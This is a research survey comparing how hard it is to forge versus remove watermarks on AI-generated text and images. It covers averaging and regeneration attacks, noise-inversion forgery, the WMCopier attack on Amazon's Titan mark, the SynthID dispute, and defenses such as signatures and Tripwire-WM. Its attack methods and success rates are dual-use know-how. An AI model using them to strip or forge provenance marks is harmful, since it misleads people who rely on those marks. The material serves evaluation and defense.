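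Access to a detector would help both attackers. In the 2024 green-list tests, using a detector to pick the best of five forgeries raised the success rate to 98–100 percent. According to *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Pang and colleagues stole a watermark that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged by using a detector that scores each sentence. Anthropic therefore protects against both attacks by restricting its text detector to approved organisations.

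### What would settle the question

The SynthID-Text experiments above used small open models and published code, and a company's own version may behave differently. For example, one feature switches the mark off for repeated contexts, and *Watermark Claims Under Test* notes that whether a phrase copied from the user's prompt counts as a repeat depends on the implementation. A widely used public version of the code doesn't count it. This choice affects how much an attacker can learn from each answer. Providers can also choose a different context length or a stricter threshold.

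Independent researchers would need to test the detectors that companies use, with thresholds fixed in advance. Carmona and colleagues measured both attacks on research watermarks and scored each watermark by whichever attack did more damage. Every watermark failed by that standard. But they measured forgery with a detector that wrongly flags 5 percent of unmarked text, an error rate too high for a school to use responsibly. Forged text that this detector flags as watermarked might not be flagged by one that is wrong on only 1 in 1,000 unmarked texts.

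Checking a low false positive rate takes far more text than most of these studies used. If a detector flags none of 3,000 unmarked passages, researchers can be about 95 percent confident that its true rate is no higher than one in 1,000, but a hundred passages are too few to establish that. The unmarked passages should include output from the forger's own model before any tampering, because that comparison revealed the problem in *DITTO*.

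The testers should collect watermarked answers through ordinary accounts, then try both attacks on several kinds of writing at 200, 500 and 1,000 tokens. People should judge the results, since the studies above relied on automatic scores. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) sets a sensible minimum standard for removal by discarding any paraphrase that changes the original's meaning too much.

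If forgers with 100,000 answers got fewer than one text in 1,000 past a deployed detector, while ordinary rewriting still removed most marks, removal would be much easier than forgery. A mark found in text would then deserve considerable trust. If forgers succeeded even one time in ten, removal would still be easier, but anyone willing to publish a few dozen texts could forge the mark.

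## How hard each attack is without the key: images

A forger who wants to mark a text has to change its words, which readers notice, but changes to an image can be harder to see. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, and few people would notice if most of them changed slightly, so an attacker can often add or remove a mark without altering what the image shows. A weakness that lets an attacker erase an image mark often lets them forge it too, but some marks are easy to erase and hard to forge, and at least one is the other way round.

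Researchers usually measure how much an attack damages a picture by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a score in decibels that compares the altered picture with the original. At 30 decibels, the typical error is about 8 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, and *WMCopier* treats changes as invisible to the eye when the PSNR is above that level. At 20 decibels, the typical error is about 25, which people can often see.

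### Patterns that repeat across images

Some schemes add nearly the same pattern to every picture. If an attacker averages many marked pictures, the subjects blur into grey, but the pattern stays. Suppose a mark makes one pixel brighter by 2 units, while ordinary pictures vary at that pixel with a standard deviation of 60. An average of 100 pictures has a standard error of 6, which hides the mark. With 5,000 pictures, the error falls to 0.85 and the mark stands out. The attacker can then subtract the estimated pattern from a marked picture to remove the mark, or add it to another picture to forge one.

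In *Can Simple Averaging Defeat Modern Watermarks?* (2024), Yang, Ci and colleagues tested an averaging attack on twelve image schemes without the key. They compared between 5 and 5,000 marked images with either unmarked versions of the same images or unrelated ones. Six of the schemes use a pattern that depends little or not at all on the image. For five of these, removal reduced the detector's accuracy to about the level of guessing or below. The other six adapt the mark to each image, and their detectors stayed more than 95 percent accurate when the attacker averaged many images.

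Yang and colleagues studied forgery most closely on Tree-Ring, a research scheme that adds a ring pattern to a diffusion model's starting noise. With the detector set to one false alarm in 100, it detected every forged mark, and it still detected the mark in 14 percent of marked pictures after removal. Most visible traces of the attack disappeared after the attacker averaged about 100 pictures, or about 50 if the unmarked versions were available.

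Averaging depends on the watermark pattern repeating across images. Yang and colleagues used it to weaken the mark of a scheme called Gaussian Shading, though this visibly damaged the pictures. Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, later averaged 5,000 pictures and could neither forge nor remove the mark. They explain that Gaussian Shading draws a fresh key for each image, which leaves nothing constant to average. The earlier test probably reused one key. When Müller and colleagues averaged 5,000 pictures marked with Tree-Ring, they could forge the mark 90 to 100 percent of the time and remove it 81 to 100 percent of the time, at roughly 28 to 31 decibels.

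Audio watermarks have the same problem, though less predictably. When Yang and colleagues subtracted an averaged pattern from recordings marked with AudioSeal, the detector's accuracy fell from 100 percent to about 75 percent. The same subtraction made marks from WavMark, another audio scheme, easier to read.

### Washing a mark out, or copying it in

Regeneration is the image equivalent of paraphrasing. The attacker passes a marked picture through an AI model that breaks down its fine detail and rebuilds it. The new picture looks much the same but may lose a faint pattern that wasn't part of the subject. The attacker doesn't need any knowledge of the mark or any other marked pictures. Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Forging and Removing Latent-Noise Diffusion Watermarks Using a Single Image*, note that earlier researchers had removed many marks this way but failed with Tree-Ring.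 Marks in the starting noise, like Tree-Ring's, also affect larger features, such as how objects are arranged, and a rebuilt picture keeps those.

Regeneration with an ordinary model can't forge a mark, because the model has never learned to produce one. *WMCopier* instead trains a diffusion model on marked pictures. When that model partly rebuilds an unmarked photograph, it adds the mark along with the detail. The attacker needs about 5,000 marked pictures but no key, detector or knowledge of the scheme. The study assumes the provider doesn't change the scheme in the meantime.

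The study tested four published schemes: DWT-DCT, HiDDeN, RivaGAN and Stable Signature. Across photographs and AI-made pictures, 86 to 100 percent of its forgeries tested as marked, at an average of about 33 decibels. All four had withstood averaging in the 2024 tests, so a mark that adapts to each picture can withstand averaging but still be vulnerable to a model that learns how the mark adapts.

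The detector in these tests had a false alarm rate of one in 20, which is far too high for practical use, but a stricter threshold would not have stopped most of the forgeries. Stable Signature hides 48 bits in each picture, and forged pictures matched 46 or 47 of them on average. A threshold of 41 matching bits would falsely flag only about three in ten million unmarked pictures.

*WMCopier* also attacked a commercial system, the watermark on Amazon's Titan image generator. The researchers generated 5,000 Titan pictures from ten prompts, which would cost about $200 at the price they give. They then forged the mark on 400 other pictures and submitted them to Amazon's own detector. It detected the mark in 99 or 100 pictures from each group of 100, usually at its highest level of confidence. The forged pictures scored about 32 or 33 decibels. Forgeries made by averaging passed only 28 to 42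 percent of the time and looked worse.

This is the strongest evidence that outsiders can forge a deployed image mark, but Amazon has since changed the system. After the researchers reported the problem, Amazon released an update on 28 March 2025 that it said "improves the watermark detection robustness" of Titan and a newer generator, Nova Canvas. The study gives no results for the updated system.

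*WMCopier* didn't test removal, so it can't show whether forging or removing these marks was easier. Its attack failed to forge Tree-Ring. Only 3 to 6 percent of those attempts passed a detector that would pass 5 percent of unmarked pictures anyway.

### Marks in the starting noise

Müller and colleagues showed in the 2024 study that an unrelated public model can often estimate a picture's starting noise well enough to forge or remove a watermark. Designers had assumed that an attacker would need the provider's own image model to work backwards to this noise, as the detector does. To forge a mark, the attacker estimates the noise behind somebody else's marked picture and alters an ordinary photograph until its estimated noise is similar. Altering a marked picture in the opposite direction removes its mark. Both attacks need just one marked picture.

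The team used Stable Diffusion 2.1, an openly available model, to attack pictures from four other models. The results below are for attacks that left the pictures at about 30 decibels. The detector allowed one false alarm in a million for Gaussian Shading and one in 100 for Tree-Ring.

| Model that made the marked picture | Gaussian Shading forged | Gaussian Shading removed | Tree-Ring forged | Tree-Ring removed |
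|---|---|---|---|---|
| A version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 retrained on anime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 100% | 100% | 99% | 88% |
| PixArt-Σ | 96% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
| FLUX.1 | 95% | 100% | 23% | 100% |

FLUX.1 is built very differently from the attacker's model, which made Tree-Ring much harder to forge but no harder to remove. Forgery works only if the provider's model recovers roughly the noise that the attacker's model predicted. A poor match between the two models makes that less likely, but it can help with removal, which only requires the provider's model to recover something else.

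Gaussian Shading can also identify which customer generated a picture. With 100,000 possible users, the detector traced every forgery it accepted to the customer whose picture the attacker had copied. The team could also generate a new picture from the recovered noise. With several attempts allowed per marked picture, this method forged Gaussian Shading 88 to 100 percent of the time and Tree-Ring 35 to 100 percent. A stricter threshold would help little because it would also reject genuinely watermarked pictures after ordinary compression or cropping.

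Jain and colleagues needed even less, only the part of a public model that compresses a picture into a smaller set of numbers. They didn't run the model backwards. Many different pictures can come from the same starting noise, so a forger only has to alter a photograph until its compressed form is close to that of a marked picture. They tested Tree-Ring, Gaussian Shading and two related schemes, RingID and WIND, on two versions of Stable Diffusion, with one marked picture per attack.

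| Scheme | Forgery succeeded | PSNR after forgery | Removal succeeded | PSNR after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 79–94% | 29–34 dB | 94–98.8% | about 20 dB |
| Gaussian Shading | 97–100% | 28–34 dB | 11–70% | 24–34 dB |
| RingID | 100% | 28–33 dB | Harder than forgery | |
| WIND | 98–100% | 27–33 dB | Harder than forgery | |

They conclude that forgery was generally easier than removal for their method. A mark that fills the starting noise leaves a strong signal in the picture, so a forger can copy enough of it to pass, while a remover has to suppress nearly all of it. Tree-Ring occupies only part of the noise, and removing it succeeded slightly more often than forging it but left the pictures in much worse condition.

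The difficulty of removing Gaussian Shading seems to come from this particular attack method, since the 2024 attack removed it every time at about 30 decibels. For every scheme except Gaussian Shading, Jain and colleagues counted a mark as present if fewer than one in 20 unmarked pictures would score as high. This low threshold lets a weak forgery pass and requires a remover to leave almost no trace. Their two target models were also closely related to the attacker's, which makes forgery easier than it was against FLUX.1.

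### A limit on forgery with the wrong model

*Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) offers a theory of why forgery works against some models and not others. It compares the forger to someone copying a recording through a lossy format. The forger tries to preserve as much information about the marked noise as possible, but a model that differs from the target distorts that information, and the forger can't remove all of the distortion.

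Let R be the amount of information the forger carries over, in bits for each value in the noise, and σ² the variance of that noise. If D₀ is the loss caused by the mismatch between the two models, their lower limit on the distortion D simplifies to

D ≥ D₀ + (σ² + D₀) × 2^(−2R)

As R grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, but D₀ remains, so even unlimited information can't lower the limit below D₀. With σ² = 1 and R = 2, a closely matched pair of models with D₀ = 0.4 gives a limit of about 0.49, while a poorly matched pair with D₀ = 1.1 gives 1.23. Lee and colleagues estimated losses close to 0.4 and 1.1 when they used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to attack Tree-Ring marks made by the same model and by FLUX.1, respectively.

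The theory predicts that forgery gets harder as the attacker's model becomes less like the one that made the watermark. The researchers' tests of six schemes mostly agree. Using Stable Diffusion 2.1, forgers who altered existing photographs succeeded every time against marks made by the same model. Against marks made by FLUX.1, they succeeded 14 percent of the time for Tree-Ring and 1 percent or less for RingID and two other ring-like or grid-like schemes. They still succeeded 88 percent of the time for Gaussian Shading and 79 percent for TAG, a similar scheme.

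So a limit on how accurately a forger can copy the noise doesn't guarantee that the forgery will fail. On the scale Lee and colleagues use, a perfect copy has an error of 0 and two unrelated samples of noise differ by about 2. When the attacker used Stable Diffusion 2.1 against Stable Diffusion XL, the error was about 1.2, closer to unrelated noise than to a perfect copy, but most of the forgeries still passed. The detector combines evidence from thousands of values, so even a weak resemblance can be enough to pass. It has to accept weak resemblances in order to recognize genuine marks after compression.

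The formula is more useful for explanation than for calculating a safe margin. It assumes that the noise follows a bell curve, and it adds together two different kinds of quantity, a measure of how much two models disagree and a squared error. An attacker can also look for a better model. Attacks with Stable Diffusion 3, which stores more detail about each picture, forged Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading marks from the older Stable Diffusion 2.1 at least 97 percent of the time.

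Under the theory, forgeries should also contain distortions that reveal them. Lee and colleagues could separate forged from genuine marks almost perfectly in most tests with mismatched models, and somewhat less well when the models were the same. This check requires the provider to know the original marked noise. The limit doesn't protect against removal, because a remover is trying to distort the noise.

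### Images built from tokens

Some newer generators build a picture from visual tokens, much as a language model builds text from words, and researchers have adapted green-list marks to them. In April 2026, Müller and colleagues tested three such schemes (IndexMark, WMAR and ClusterMark) and BitMark, which works on individual bits. Their attackers had one marked picture and no key. The detection threshold allowed one false alarm in 100.

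The three token schemes behaved much like text. Without the provider's model, forgery succeeded only 6 to 10 percent of the time, at 32 to 34 decibels. The detector converts a picture back into tokens, so a forger has to make enough patches of a photograph convert into tokens the key selects, while a remover only has to make enough of them convert into other tokens. The gentlest removal attack succeeded 22 to 58 percent of the time at about 32 decibels. Rebuilding the picture from slightly wrong tokens raised success to between 61 and 97 percent but lowered the decibel score to between 20 and 22. A separate measure of perceived similarity suggested the damage was less obvious than those scores imply.

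Repeated regeneration with a diffusion model erased 97 to 98 percent of the IndexMark and WMAR marks and 71 percent of the ClusterMark marks, but it considerably reduced image quality. ClusterMark groups similar tokens, so replacing a token with a similar one often leaves the mark intact.

Keeping the provider's encoder secret matters a lot for some of these schemes. An attacker with the detector's exact encoder could forge IndexMark every time and ClusterMark 79 percent of the time, but WMAR only 15 percent of the time. Müller and colleagues suggest that the generator used in many of the IndexMark and ClusterMark tests is easier to attack because it describes each token with only 8 numbers, while the others use 256.

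BitMark, by contrast, was harder to remove than to forge. No regeneration attack removed it from a single picture, and the best attack by an outsider removed it only 12 percent of the time. An outsider with a well-chosen public encoder could forge it 88 percent of the time at nearly 32 decibels. A simpler forgery, which needed no image model, added a faint regular pattern to photographs. At 35.5 decibels, the typical result scored so high that an unmarked picture would match it by chance only about 3 times in 10^17.

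The design explains both results. A large picture contains so many bits that a slight imbalance is overwhelming evidence of a mark, and an attacker has to correct nearly all of the imbalance to remove it. But a bit has only two values, so there are few possible rules for which bits to favour. The standard rule favours changes between 0 and 1, which leaves a regular pattern that an outsider can imitate. An attacker who knew the rule and had the provider's encoder could also remove the mark every time, with almost no damage to the picture.

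BitMark's purpose makes forgery harder to prevent. It is meant to recognise pictures from models trained on marked images, and those pictures carry only a weak trace of the watermark. If 10 percent of the training images were marked, a typical picture from the model gets a score that about one in 4,000 unmarked pictures would also reach. A detector sensitive enough to detect these pictures will also accept many forgeries.

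### The SynthID dispute

None of these studies tested SynthID, the mark that Google adds to finished images. *WMCopier* left it out because outsiders had no access to a detector that could confirm the results. The closest thing to a public test came in April 2026, when a software developer using the name Aloshdenny said he had reverse-engineered the system and could strip the mark from AI-made pictures and insert it into others. Google said this wasn't true. Weatherbed (2026) answered "Kind of, but not really" in *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*, an article for The Verge.

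The developer published code and said he worked from about 200 pictures made with Gemini, without special access, according to AI Directory's *developer claims google synthid watermark can be copied or weakened*. He claimed less success at removal than the headlines did. AIChief's *googles ai watermark system cracked* reports that he couldn't completely remove SynthID in his tests and called it "genuinely good engineering". He appears to have made some marks harder for the detector to recognise. That could still be enough for someone trying to remove a watermark, who only needs a negative result, even if traces of the mark survive.

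Google denied that the tool could "systematically remove" its marks, in a reply to The Verge quoted by AI Directory. That wording leaves open whether the tool sometimes works, and it doesn't mention insertion. Google rejected the claim as a whole, but the reports describe no measurements released by Google. AI Productivity noted at the time that neither side had produced a rigorous demonstration tested by a third party.

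The episode is therefore some evidence that outsiders can weaken SynthID, and weaker evidence that they can forge it. To show forgery, the developer would have needed to add the mark to many photographs and have Google's detector find it, with unmarked photographs for comparison. The answer matters more now than it did in April, because OpenAI adopted SynthID in May.

### Which attack is easier for each kind of mark

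The table compares results for attackers who had neither the key nor the provider's model.

| Kind of mark | Marked pictures a forger needed | Forgery succeeded | Removal succeeded | False alarms allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring with a repeated pattern, attacked by averaging | 5,000 | 90–100% | 81–100% | 1 in 100 |
| Tree-Ring, attacked with another image model | 1 | 23–100% | 86–100% | 1 in 100 |
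| Gaussian Shading, attacked with another image model | 1 | 95–100% | 100% | 1 in a million |
| Four published marks that adapt to the picture | 5,000 | 86–100% | Not tested | 1 in 20 |
| Amazon's mark before March 2025 | 5,000 | 99–100% | Not tested | Set by Amazon |
| Green-list marks on image tokens | 1 | 6–10% | 22–58%, or 61–97% with more damage | 1 in 100 |
| BitMark | 1 | 88% | 12% | 1 in 100 |

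An attacker who can estimate a repeated pattern or a mark in the starting noise can add it or remove it, so these marks are open to both attacks. The token schemes are safer from forgery, because forging a mark takes more precision than disrupting one. Researchers have convincingly forged the kind of mark Google and Amazon use, which a trained network adds to the finished picture, but their study didn't try to remove the same marks.

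Romero reported that Google released its detector worldwide in October 2026, which makes a proper test of SynthID much easier. An independent team could collect marked pictures through ordinary accounts and agree with Google and OpenAI on how many it may submit for checking. It should try both attacks on the same kinds of picture, with the same limit on visible damage, and have people judge the results at full size. If none of 300 forgeries passed, the team could be about 95 percent confident that the true success rate was below 1 percent.

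The team should also put ordinary photographs through the same processing, with an unmarked picture as the source. If the detector reports a mark in those photographs, that is a false alarm, not a successful forgery. The team should then take a screenshot of each forgery that passes, run it through a social platform's compression, and check it again, because *WMCopier* found that forged marks usually survive such changes a little less well than genuine ones.

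Repeating the attacks with 1, 200 and 5,000 marked pictures would help to show whether forgery and removal exploit the same weakness. If both improve as the collection grows, the attacker is probably learning something about the mark that helps with both. If regeneration removes most marks without any collection while forgery fails even with 5,000 pictures, a detected mark deserves much more trust than a missing one. Amazon's updated system needs the same test, starting with the attack that succeeded before the update.

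## Whether one watermark can resist both attacks

Green-list marks on image tokens are easier to erase than to forge, and the reverse is true of BitMark. Theory suggests that a mark is unlikely to survive a determined attempt to remove it, but cryptography can prevent most forgery. However, a cryptographically protected mark tends to break after even a slight edit. If a mark tolerates edits, a forger can add false words to the content and the mark will still be there.

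### Why no mark survives every attacker

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, prove that an attacker can remove any watermark without lowering the quality of the content if two assumptions hold. The attacker must be able to judge whether a new version answers the prompt as well as the watermarked one. The attacker must also be able to make small random changes that preserve quality at least some of the time, and a reasonable number of these changes must be enough to turn any good answer into any other.

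The attack is a random walk. The attacker changes a few words, keeps the change if the text is still as good, and repeats. After enough steps, the text no longer depends on the original, so it has no connection with the key. The detector will then find a mark no more often than in text written without the key, which is its false positive rate. If that rate is one in 100,000, the attack fails about once in 100,000 tries. A low false positive rate therefore helps the attacker, because nearly all good answers are unmarked.

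The final text can differ in meaning from the original. A student only needs an essay that would get the same grade, even if it makes quite different points. Someone who wants to keep a particular false claim has a harder task, because fewer versions of the text would be acceptable.

The second assumption fails when a prompt has only one good answer, such as the solution to a set of equations in a fixed format, but then the model has no freedom to hide a mark either. Zhang and colleagues use this to explain why they expect better models to favour the attacker. A prompt could ask for an essay that also meets an arbitrary numerical condition so strict that only one good essay is likely to meet it. A model capable of complying would have no room for a mark.

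The theorem applies to "strong" watermarks, which are meant to resist any attacker with limited computing power. A "weak" watermark only has to survive a specified list of changes, and the proof does not rule out one that survives compression, cropping or a few replaced words.

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three text watermarks, using Llama 2 7B. The average detection score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for a green-list watermark, from 8.2 to 1.5 for a variant with one fixed green list, and from 3.5 to 0.7 for a scheme that leaves word probabilities unchanged on average. GPT-4 compared the texts before and after the attack on a scale from −1 (the original is clearly better) to +1, and its average scores, between −0.07 and −0.09, slightly favored the originals.

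Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, argue that neither assumption holds well in practice. To test the second, they took two answers to the same prompt, ran a walk from one of them, and asked a language model which answer the result came from. If the walk had gone far enough, the model could only have guessed, but it was right in 98.8 percent of 4,555 tests, even after walks of up to 1,000 word changes. Stronger models resolved the remaining cases.

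They also found that automatic judges of quality make many mistakes. The best one scored 77 out of 100 on a standard measure of agreement with human ratings. Walks guided by a judge that takes less compute removed the mark 26 percent of the time on average. Volunteers reviewed a sample of these successes and found that about 60 percent were worse than the original, so the average rate of removal without loss of quality is about 10 percent.

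Success rates varied widely around that average. Against SIR, a watermark based on the meaning of the preceding words, a walk that rewrote one sentence at a time succeeded 75 percent of the time, or 49 percent after the quality review. A model could still identify the starting text of nearly all the sentence-by-sentence walks, so an attacker can get past the detector without moving as far from the original as the theorem requires.

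The study is good evidence that this general-purpose attack is slow, but weaker evidence that text watermarks are hard to remove. In the tests described earlier, a single rewording by another language model removed the SynthID-Text watermark more than 90 percent of the time. Harel-Canada and colleagues also acknowledge that longer walks or better judges might succeed, and their judges were models from 2024 or earlier.

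They raise one objection that may remain even with better judges. Turning one good story into a completely different one by small steps may mean passing through versions that make no sense, which a strict quality check would reject. Small steps alone may then be unable to reach some good answers, but an attacker could still reach them by making larger changes or temporarily accepting a bad draft.

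### What a signature can guarantee

An attacker removing a watermark can succeed with any of an enormous number of unmarked texts. A forger needs a text that the detector accepts as watermarked, and a designer can make the set of such texts as small as they like.

Digital signatures resist forgery. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the provider's private key can produce a valid signature for a message the provider never signed, however many signed messages they have collected. The number collected matters because forgers learn which words a green-list watermark favors by collecting marked answers.

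Zhang and colleagues mention a scheme by Fairoze and colleagues that hides the signature in the text by rejection sampling, which means generating candidates and discarding those that don't fit. The provider signs an opening passage. The model then proposes several versions of each phrase that follows, and the program keeps one that a public formula converts into the next bit of the signature. The detector contains no secret, so the provider can publish it without helping forgers. Publishing it does help removers, who can then test their edits themselves as often as they like.

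The signature takes up a lot of text. If it were 512 bits long and each four-token phrase carried one bit, it would need 2,048 tokens, about ten times the length at which the European code begins to require a mark. If light editing changed one phrase in a hundred at random, all 512 bits would survive only 0.6 percent of the time. The provider can add spare bits that let a checker repair damaged ones, but these take up still more text. Spare bits also don't help when someone edits the opening passage, because the signature is valid only for the exact words the provider signed, and a single edit can invalidate it (Pang, Hu and colleagues, *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, 2024).

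### One changed word

A watermark that tolerates edits has the opposite problem, because it can remain detectable after someone changes the text's meaning. Suppose a heating company's chatbot writes a 200-token safety notice that includes "Leave the boiler switched off until an engineer has checked it." Somebody changes "off" to "on" and posts the notice as the company's advice.

If the notice has a green-list mark and 160 green tokens, its score is 8.5. Replacing one word can turn at most two tokens red, the new word and the one after it, so the score is still at least 8.2. Bringing the expected score below the usual threshold would take more than 50 scattered replacements. A stricter detector wouldn't solve this, because one that rejected the notice over a single changed word would also reject it after somebody corrected a spelling mistake.

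Pang and colleagues call this piggyback spoofing and show that it works at scale. They asked GPT-4 to change fewer than three words in each marked passage so that it became inaccurate or reversed its meaning. Ninety-four percent of the results still scored above 4. The researchers read 100 of them and judged 92 to be fluent and false. In another test, they inserted offensive words at random and found that a typical 200-token passage could absorb at least 40 of them before the mark disappeared. They could insert more words when the mark was more robust.

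This is by far the easiest way to forge a text mark, because it needs only one genuine answer, whereas the imitation attacks on SynthID-Text needed 10,000 or more. But it is less flexible. A forger who wants the mark on an existing article, or on a text unlike anything the model would agree to write, still has to imitate the key.

The altered boiler notice is a forgery only under the strict definition, which covers any text that differs from the provider's output. A detector that finds the mark correctly indicates that the company's model chose nearly all of the words. The harm comes from readers who take the mark as a guarantee of every word. Pang and colleagues conclude that a robust mark shouldn't by itself be used as proof of authenticity.

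### Giving two answers instead of one

A designer can avoid part of the conflict by having the detector check separately whether the provider's system helped produce the content and whether anyone has changed it since. Bileve, a text watermark that Wang and colleagues describe, combines a detectable mark with a signature of the generated tokens. If the mark is present but the signature fails, the detector flags the text as tampered with.

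Bileve should detect that the boiler notice was altered. It would report a corrected comma the same way, so readers learn that the text has changed but not whether the change matters. The scheme also alters how the model selects words, which may affect quality, and a thorough rewrite can still remove both the watermark and the signature.

Christ and Gunn proposed a related idea called unforgeable public attribution. A public check confirms only what the provider signed, and a separate detector tests for a more robust mark. Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024) state in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* that combining this idea with their image watermark gives provable resistance to forgery.

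The watermark uses a pseudorandom code, a pattern that looks random to anyone without the key but that the key holder can recognise even after damage. A diffusion model's starting noise is a long list of positive and negative numbers, and the code determines their signs. In a simplified version, the key lists 1,000 groups of three positions, and the provider chooses signs so that the three numbers in every group have a positive product. In ordinary noise, about 500 groups would have a positive product by chance. If compression later flips one sign in five, about 608 of the watermarked groups still have a positive product, which is nearly seven standard deviations above chance.

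Larger groups are harder for an outsider to discover but break more easily. With groups of six, the same damage would leave only about 523 passing, too close to 500 to prove anything.

The researchers call the mark undetectable, meaning that nobody without the key can feasibly distinguish marked pictures from unmarked ones. The mark therefore can't lower quality by any measure a computer can feasibly calculate. They also hid 512 bits in each picture, enough for a digital signature, and this version survived common attacks nearly as well as the basic mark. For practical reasons, their tests used smaller parameters than the proof requires. Wang and colleagues report that cryptographers have since found weaknesses in the code at practical sizes.

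Even perfect undetectability doesn't prevent forgery, because an attacker can reuse marked noise. Wang and colleagues tested this mark and Gaussian Shading++, a later version of Gaussian Shading that also uses a pseudorandom code. With no further defence, detectors accepted 98 to 100 percent of photographs to which a forger had transferred the noise from someone else's picture, and 69 to 97 percent of new pictures the forger had generated from such noise.

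A hidden signature can prevent this kind of forgery only if it covers what the picture shows. If it covers only a message, such as a user's name, the forger can copy the message and its signature along with the noise, and both remain valid on the wrong picture.

Undetectability doesn't make a mark hard to remove either. The attack in *Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking* (Lee, Fang and colleagues, 2025) exploits the fact that the code depends only on the signs of the numbers in the noise. A small change can flip the sign of a number close to zero, and anyone who can estimate the noise can see which numbers those are. For normally distributed noise, flipping a tenth of the signs by adding random noise requires a typical change of about 0.32 per number, while flipping the tenth nearest to zero requires only about 0.05. Under some settings, the attack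 needed only a fifteenth of the distortion that random noise did.

They also propose applying a secret rotation to the noise to hide which numbers are near zero. They prove that no attacker can then do better than adding random noise, as long as the code looks random and the detector also accepts every pattern close to a marked one. This is compatible with the theorem about random walks, because enough random noise still removes the mark. The proof also covers only limited changes to the starting noise, so it gives no guarantee against someone who has another model redraw the scene.

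### Tying the mark to what a picture shows

A signature on the exact pixels would stop verifying as soon as a website compressed the picture, so designers tie the mark to a looser description of the content. If the description records only "a dog on grass", a forger can reuse the mark on any picture of a dog on grass. Adding detail makes forgery harder, but an attacker can break the mark by altering any detail it depends on. If the description records every hair, compression alone changes it, and the genuine picture fails the check.

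*MetaSeal* embeds a cryptographic mark that depends on the image, so a mark copied to a different picture should fail the check. It verifies the mark cryptographically instead of using a trained detector that an attacker might fool, and it makes malicious changes visible to the person checking. The mark is also meant to survive harmless processing, but the support for this is experimental, because a signature scheme can guarantee that nobody signs new content but not that the hidden signature stays readable. An attacker can still try to damage the mark until the signature can't be read.

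Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the conflict more directly in *CSGuard*. During the later steps of generation, their method makes the developing picture satisfy equations based on a secret table of numbers. The detector applies the same equations when it works backwards to the starting noise. A forger who doesn't know these equations should recover the wrong noise and generate a picture without a valid mark. In the main test, the method cut the success rate of such forgeries from 100 percent to 28 percent, while the detector still found the mark in every genuine picture.

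The designers can vary how much of the generation process uses the equations. As they raised that share from 10 to 90 percent, forgery success fell from 94 percent to nearly zero. But detection of genuine marks also fell, from 100 percent to zero, and the pictures matched their prompts less well. They chose 40 percent as a compromise.

The 28 percent figure also depends on the forger using a different image model from the provider's. When both used Stable Diffusion 2.1, 94 percent of forgeries passed. Lai and colleagues calculate that guessing the secret table is practically impossible, but a forger who uses the provider's model doesn't need the table. They acknowledge this weakness, which is serious for any provider whose model is public. The tests seem to have been small, since the reported success rates are all consistent with multiples of 1/32. If the main result was 9 successful forgeries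 out of 32, the true rate could plausibly be from about 15 to 45 percent.

CSGuard's detector still found the watermark in 88 to 91 percent of pictures after two kinds of removal attack that regenerate the picture, and in 75 percent after a third. After another removal attack, it found the mark in only 6 percent, but the altered pictures matched their prompts noticeably less well.

Zhu, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks*, use the content to decide where in the noise to put the mark and at which step of generation to add it. One earlier removal attack pushes the noise away from the mark until the pattern is reversed, so their detector also looks for the reversed pattern. The method did better than earlier ones against three removal attacks and three forgery attacks, but Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know how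 the scheme works. It would be fairer to test the method against an attacker who does know, as Kerckhoffs's principle assumes.

### Catching a mark on the wrong picture

Tripwire-WM, designed by Wang and colleagues, comes closest to resisting both attacks. Pseudorandom codes use only the signs of the numbers in the starting noise, which leaves their sizes free. Tripwire-WM uses those sizes to store a 128-bit description of the picture. It needs this description before it generates the final picture, so it first generates a draft, describes it and writes the description into the noise. This doubles the time per picture from three seconds to six.

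A forger who copies the noise also copies the description of the original picture. If the mark is valid but the description doesn't match the picture being checked, the detector reports a forgery, and the provider can use a serial number in the mark to identify which of its pictures the forger used. If a genuine picture is too damaged for the detector to read the description, the detector normally reports the result as unverified rather than as a forgery.

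On everyday scenes, the detector accepted at most 1.8 percent of new pictures generated from copied noise. On more elaborate prompts, which differed more from the descriptions used in training, it accepted 10 to 13 percent. It accepted none of the real photographs to which a forger had transferred the noise, but each of those tests used only 100 photographs, so the true rate could be as high as 3 percent. In some of these tests, the forger had the provider's own image model, which was enough to defeat CSGuard.

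Robustness fell only slightly. After compression, blurring and regeneration, the detector accepted at least 85 percent of genuine pictures. This was at most about 3 percentage points below the rate for the underlying watermark alone. The detector wrongly flagged at most 1 percent of genuine pictures as forgeries. SemBind, an earlier design that ties the signs themselves to the content, lost up to 24 points.

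So designers don't have to give up much robustness to stop forgers from moving a mark to an unrelated picture. Small changes that matter are harder to stop, as with the boiler notice. The description distinguishes a dog from a cat but not one dog from another, so a forger who keeps the scene and swaps the individual will probably pass. In a photograph of a politician taking an envelope, that swap would change the most important fact, which is who took it.

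The protection also requires the neural network that writes the descriptions to stay secret. When the researchers gave the forger that network, up to 83 percent of slightly adjusted forgeries passed. An additional check stopped all of these, but it has not been tested against a forger who knows about it. The network lacks a key's mathematical guarantees, and Wang and colleagues assume that forgers can't query the detector to learn about it. A provider that opened the detector to the public, as Google and OpenAI have done with theirs, would at least have to limit queries.

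### Checking against stored copies

A provider could instead keep a fingerprint of everything it generates and accept a mark only if the content matches a stored fingerprint. It would then reject even a perfect copy of the mark on someone else's photograph, because it has no record of generating that photograph. Gowal and colleagues mention searching for stored copies as a complement to watermarking, and they write that the watermark itself cannot be perfectly secure. No published test seems to measure how well stored fingerprints protect against forgery.

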